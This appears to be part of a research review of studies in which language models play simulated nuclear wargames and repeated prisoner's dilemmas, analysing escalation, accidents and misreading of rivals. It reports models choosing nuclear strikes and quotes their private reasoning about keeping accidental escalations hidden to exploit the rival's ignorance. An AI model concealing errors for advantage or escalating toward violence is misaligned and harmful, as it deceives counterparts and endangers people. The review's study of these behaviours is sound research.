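Payne concludes that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. When two copies of Claude played each other, each rated the other as highly credible, both reached the nuclear part of the escalation ladder by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Payne argues that leaders who believed each other's threats became more confident about acting first.

There is little evidence for this. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game ran for the full 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 1. Of the two games with high credibility, one was fast and the other very slow, and they used different scenarios.

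The idea still matters here because it challenges the hope that agents would de-escalate if they could see each other's intentions. In Claude's game, each side understood fairly well that the other intended to win.

### Accidents that only one side knows about

Payne also built in something very like the missed payment. Whenever a leader chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. That leader learned that the escalation was an accident, but the rival saw only the action.

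There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited leaders to consider revealing them, but according to Payne, no model ever explicitly told its rival that an escalation had been unintended.

The private reasoning he quotes suggests why. Claude noted that its rival didn't know the escalation was accidental, and thought this might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 expected its accident to make the rival think it was "willing to escalate unpredictably", and Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its gains. These leaders knew what the other side didn't know and kept quiet because they saw an advantage in it, which is the opposite of an illusion of transparency.

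One passage is harder to interpret. Claude worried that an accident "may have revealed my reluctance to intentionally escalate". A rival that saw only a bold move would learn nothing from it about reluctance, so Claude may have assumed that the rival knew the move was accidental. It may also have meant that the rival had noticed it pulling back afterwards. Payne offers these quotations as illustrations and doesn't count the reasons for silence across all 46 accidents, so there could be a few more cases like this one.

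The game gave leaders good reasons to keep quiet about accidents. An accident moved a leader up the escalation ladder, which tended to gain it territory, and admitting the accident would have revealed poor control of nuclear weapons. Agent A in the payment example has no such incentive, since it gains nothing from letting B think that it withheld the money deliberately. The order of play also delayed any explanation until after the rival's first response. If an accident happened on turn 5, the leader could mention it in its public statement on turn 6, but the rival would read that statement only after choosing its move for turn 6.

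Sometimes there was no chance to explain. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique of the study, points out that two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from accidents that pushed GPT-5.2's choices to the top of the ladder, and that both games ended at once. The critique also objects that accidents only made actions more aggressive, whereas a neutral source of error would sometimes have made them milder.

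### How the other side read the accidents

Rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described Claude as showing "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this mistake the fundamental attribution error, the same habit of blaming character that Abbaschian calls Attributional Distortion.

That may be too harsh on the models. By Payne's figures, a leader's action exceeded its signal by at least 50 points about 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents were among them, more than half of these overshoots were intentional. A rival was therefore right to suspect intent and erred only if it ignored the possibility of an accident. Any leader that had had an accident of its own had reason to consider that possibility. The briefings also encouraged suspicion. Alpha's describes Beta's leader as erratic and prone to dramatic escalation.

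The rival is in B's position in these cases. The escalation claim depends on how A interprets B's response, and the evidence about that is indirect. A leader who expects its accident to look like boldness has no reason to be surprised when the rival retaliates, or to think the rival knew it was an accident. The passages from GPT-5.2 and Gemini are therefore evidence against the second link as well as the first.

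Payne's game shows that a hidden accident can be followed by silence on one side and suspicion on the other. It can't show how much the secrecy added to the escalation, because the accidents raised the level of violence by themselves. Only three games had no accident, and there was no game in which both sides learned that one had happened.

### Mistakes in repeated games

Payne compares his game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, but both players do better if they keep cooperating than if they keep defecting. To study mistakes, experimenters can add noise by flipping some of the players' moves at random.

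Random errors can ruin cooperation even when neither player misjudges what the other knows. Suppose both players use tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. After one accidental defection, they take turns punishing each other until another error changes the pattern. In the long run they defect half the time, however rare the errors are. A player who could say "that was a mistake", or who let a single defection pass, would stop the cycle.

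No published experiment seems to test this directly with language models. In such a test, the models would choose each move as they go, and only the mover would know that a defection was an error and be free to say so. Three studies each cover part of this design.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) includes matches in which every move has a 10% chance of flipping. The models write their strategies in advance, the researchers convert each strategy into a computer program, and the programs, rather than the models, play each other for 1,000 rounds. A program can't explain a flipped move, and it forgives one only if the model wrote forgiveness into its strategy.

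To test forgiveness, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. After the defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. This is encouraging for B's side of the payment example, because one general sentence about fallibility was enough to restore cooperation, without an explanation of the particular defection.

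GPT-4 may not have misread the program. When Akata and colleagues told it exactly what the program would do, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points, so its refusal to forgive may just have been self-interest. The program's defection also wasn't really an error, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

The third study comes closest to the misreading of a response. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) had a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, play 30 rounds without noise against simple programs. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they probed what kind of opponent it thought it was facing. Against tit for tat, it ended almost half the rounds with the wrong answer. As mutual defections piled up, it increasingly took the program for one that always defects, and so it kept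 defecting. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended in a wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning.

Tit for tat never defects first, so the model had started each of these conflicts and then attributed it to the other side's character. Private context played no part, since the record included both players' moves. However, the model was shown only the last ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is playing tit for tat or always defecting. Chaipat and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors are of this kind. An agent whose software has compacted its history could likewise have a record of the other side's hostility but not of what provoked it.

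### The 2024 wargame and attempts to calm it

Worries about escalation by language models go back to a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Eight nations, all played by the same model, chose each day from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The models tested included GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and all of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear strikes occurred in rare cases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The experiment never varied what one nation knew about another, so it is weak evidence about why any of them escalated. The models are also several generations old.

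In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful starting scenario with a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. With the default settings, nations had an average score of 6.37.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
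|---|---|---|
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation, added to the prompt | (less than one point lower) | 8% |
| Private notes on balancing goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in the model's choices | 3.33 | 48% |
| Private notes on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The summary in the first row is the closest thing in this literature to a warning about unshared context. It reminded each nation that adversaries might misinterpret its actions and that it should pair new capabilities with clear messages, but it had the smallest effect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the nations only had to read the summary, while they had to write up to 250 words for the notes before acting. Still, the most effective prompt simply asked for de-escalation, which would work whatever an agent believed about its rivals. Reducing the randomness nearly halved the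 score without changing what any nation knew.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model and ten runs per condition are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, as they partly concede. A bigger gap for this report is that they measured actions but didn't examine whether nations explained themselves or how they interpreted one another.

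The most recent study of this kind, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), has no opponent. It asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models picked from a fixed list of actions, such as threatening conventional force or using nuclear weapons, and answered every prompt five times. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of responses to the escalation scenarios, depending on the model. Because the models advise a state once and never see the reply, the study does not test whether they leave their reasons unsaid or misread a reaction.

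Such answers were unstable in the benchmark, where all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Payne ran most combinations of models and scenario once, so some of the differences he reports between models might disappear if he ran the games again.

### Escalating for other reasons

A prompt can also lead a model to escalate. In one of Payne's scenarios, a leader reads that its opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever strikes first will survive. Both leaders seem to get this text. In this scenario, Gemini started the tournament's only deliberate all-out war, on turn 4. But Claude doubted the intelligence and opened by offering to return its forces to their starting positions. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear response made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. The language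 a model reasons in may also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

Assigned roles have a similar effect. Seven of the eight models in the benchmark chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The scenarios were otherwise identical, so the models were drawing on what they had learned about the country. If two such agents interacted, each might act out its assigned country's reputation, and the result could look like mutual misunderstanding.

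The models' training may also push them toward escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on backing down or accepting defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This would fit Payne's finding that no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but neither paper tests the explanation. Payne thinks that training on human feedback restrained GPT-5.2, at least until a deadline made defeat certain. Similarly, the model that escalated most in Rivera and colleagues' wargame was the only one without such training.

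Finally, a model may escalate because it has understood the situation correctly. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains ground. GPT-5.2 held back in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all. With deadlines, it won six of eight. In one of those, a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without nuclear weapons, used a tactical one and won. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. But GPT-5.2 hadn't misread its rival or the rules, so more shared context would not have stopped it.

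Recognising a misunderstanding did not always help either. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. In another, against a copy of itself, it described the dangerous spiral they were in and then launched several nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would show every other rival that pressure worked.
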